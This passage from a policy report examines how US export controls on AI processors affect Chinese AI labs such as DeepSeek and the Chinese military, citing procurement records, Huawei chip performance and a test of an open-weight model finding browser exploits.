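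A shortage of processors also slows research, because labs learn by running experiments, most of which fail. If an experiment takes 1,000 processors (an invented figure), a lab with 100,000 can run 100 at a time and a lab with a million can run 1,000. The smaller lab can copy what its rival publishes, but it will make fewer discoveries of its own. This disadvantage could grow if American labs publish less.

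DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, has said that computing power is its biggest constraint, according to McGuire. Its researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as an H100. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend processors but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to NVIDIA. Running a finished model on Huawei's processors is easier than training one, because far fewer processors have to work together. In December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's processors were already handling substantial user traffic.

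Chinese processors may be catching up in training. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If the claim is true, DeepSeek's failure with R2 is no longer a good guide to what processors from Huawei and its Chinese rivals can do.

### What the Chinese military needs

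Most weapons need little computing power. A missile can steer itself with chips several generations old, and Russia has kept getting such chips through traders. A drone that recognises vehicles can run a small model on one modest processor, which SMIC could make. Controls on EUV machines and the best AI processors hardly affect weapons like these.

Armed forces need much more computing power to search large numbers of satellite images, simulate nuclear explosions or run many AI agents at once. The United States tried to restrict simulation in 2015, when BIS put four Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List because it believed they were doing nuclear weapons work. Intel could no longer supply processors to upgrade one of their machines. The ban delayed that upgrade, but in 2016 China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, which used Chinese-designed processors.

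Public procurement records show that the Chinese military has sought American AI chips, mostly in small numbers. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips it identified in 24 contracts from 2020. In January 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese tender documents showed military bodies and universities with military ties had obtained banned NVIDIA processors, often only a few at a time. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek's models.

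These records are good evidence that the controls did not stop small purchases. They are much weaker evidence about large systems, since the military would probably not advertise its most sensitive projects. A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether the equipment arrived or proved useful. The charges over Megaspeed's customers with alleged military ties suggest larger deliveries, but no court has yet ruled on them.

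A general shortage of processors would probably hurt Chinese companies before it hurt the military, because the government can give the military priority for Huawei's processors. Even 10,000 processors would be less than 1% of Huawei's estimated output in 2026. The controls may still weaken the military indirectly, by slowing the commercial labs whose models it uses.

The military can also download open-weight models, and some already have obvious military uses. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the weaknesses from security fixes that had not yet reached users. An attack like this needs very little computing power, but searching thousands of programs for weaknesses at once would need far more, so a shortage of processors could limit the military there too.
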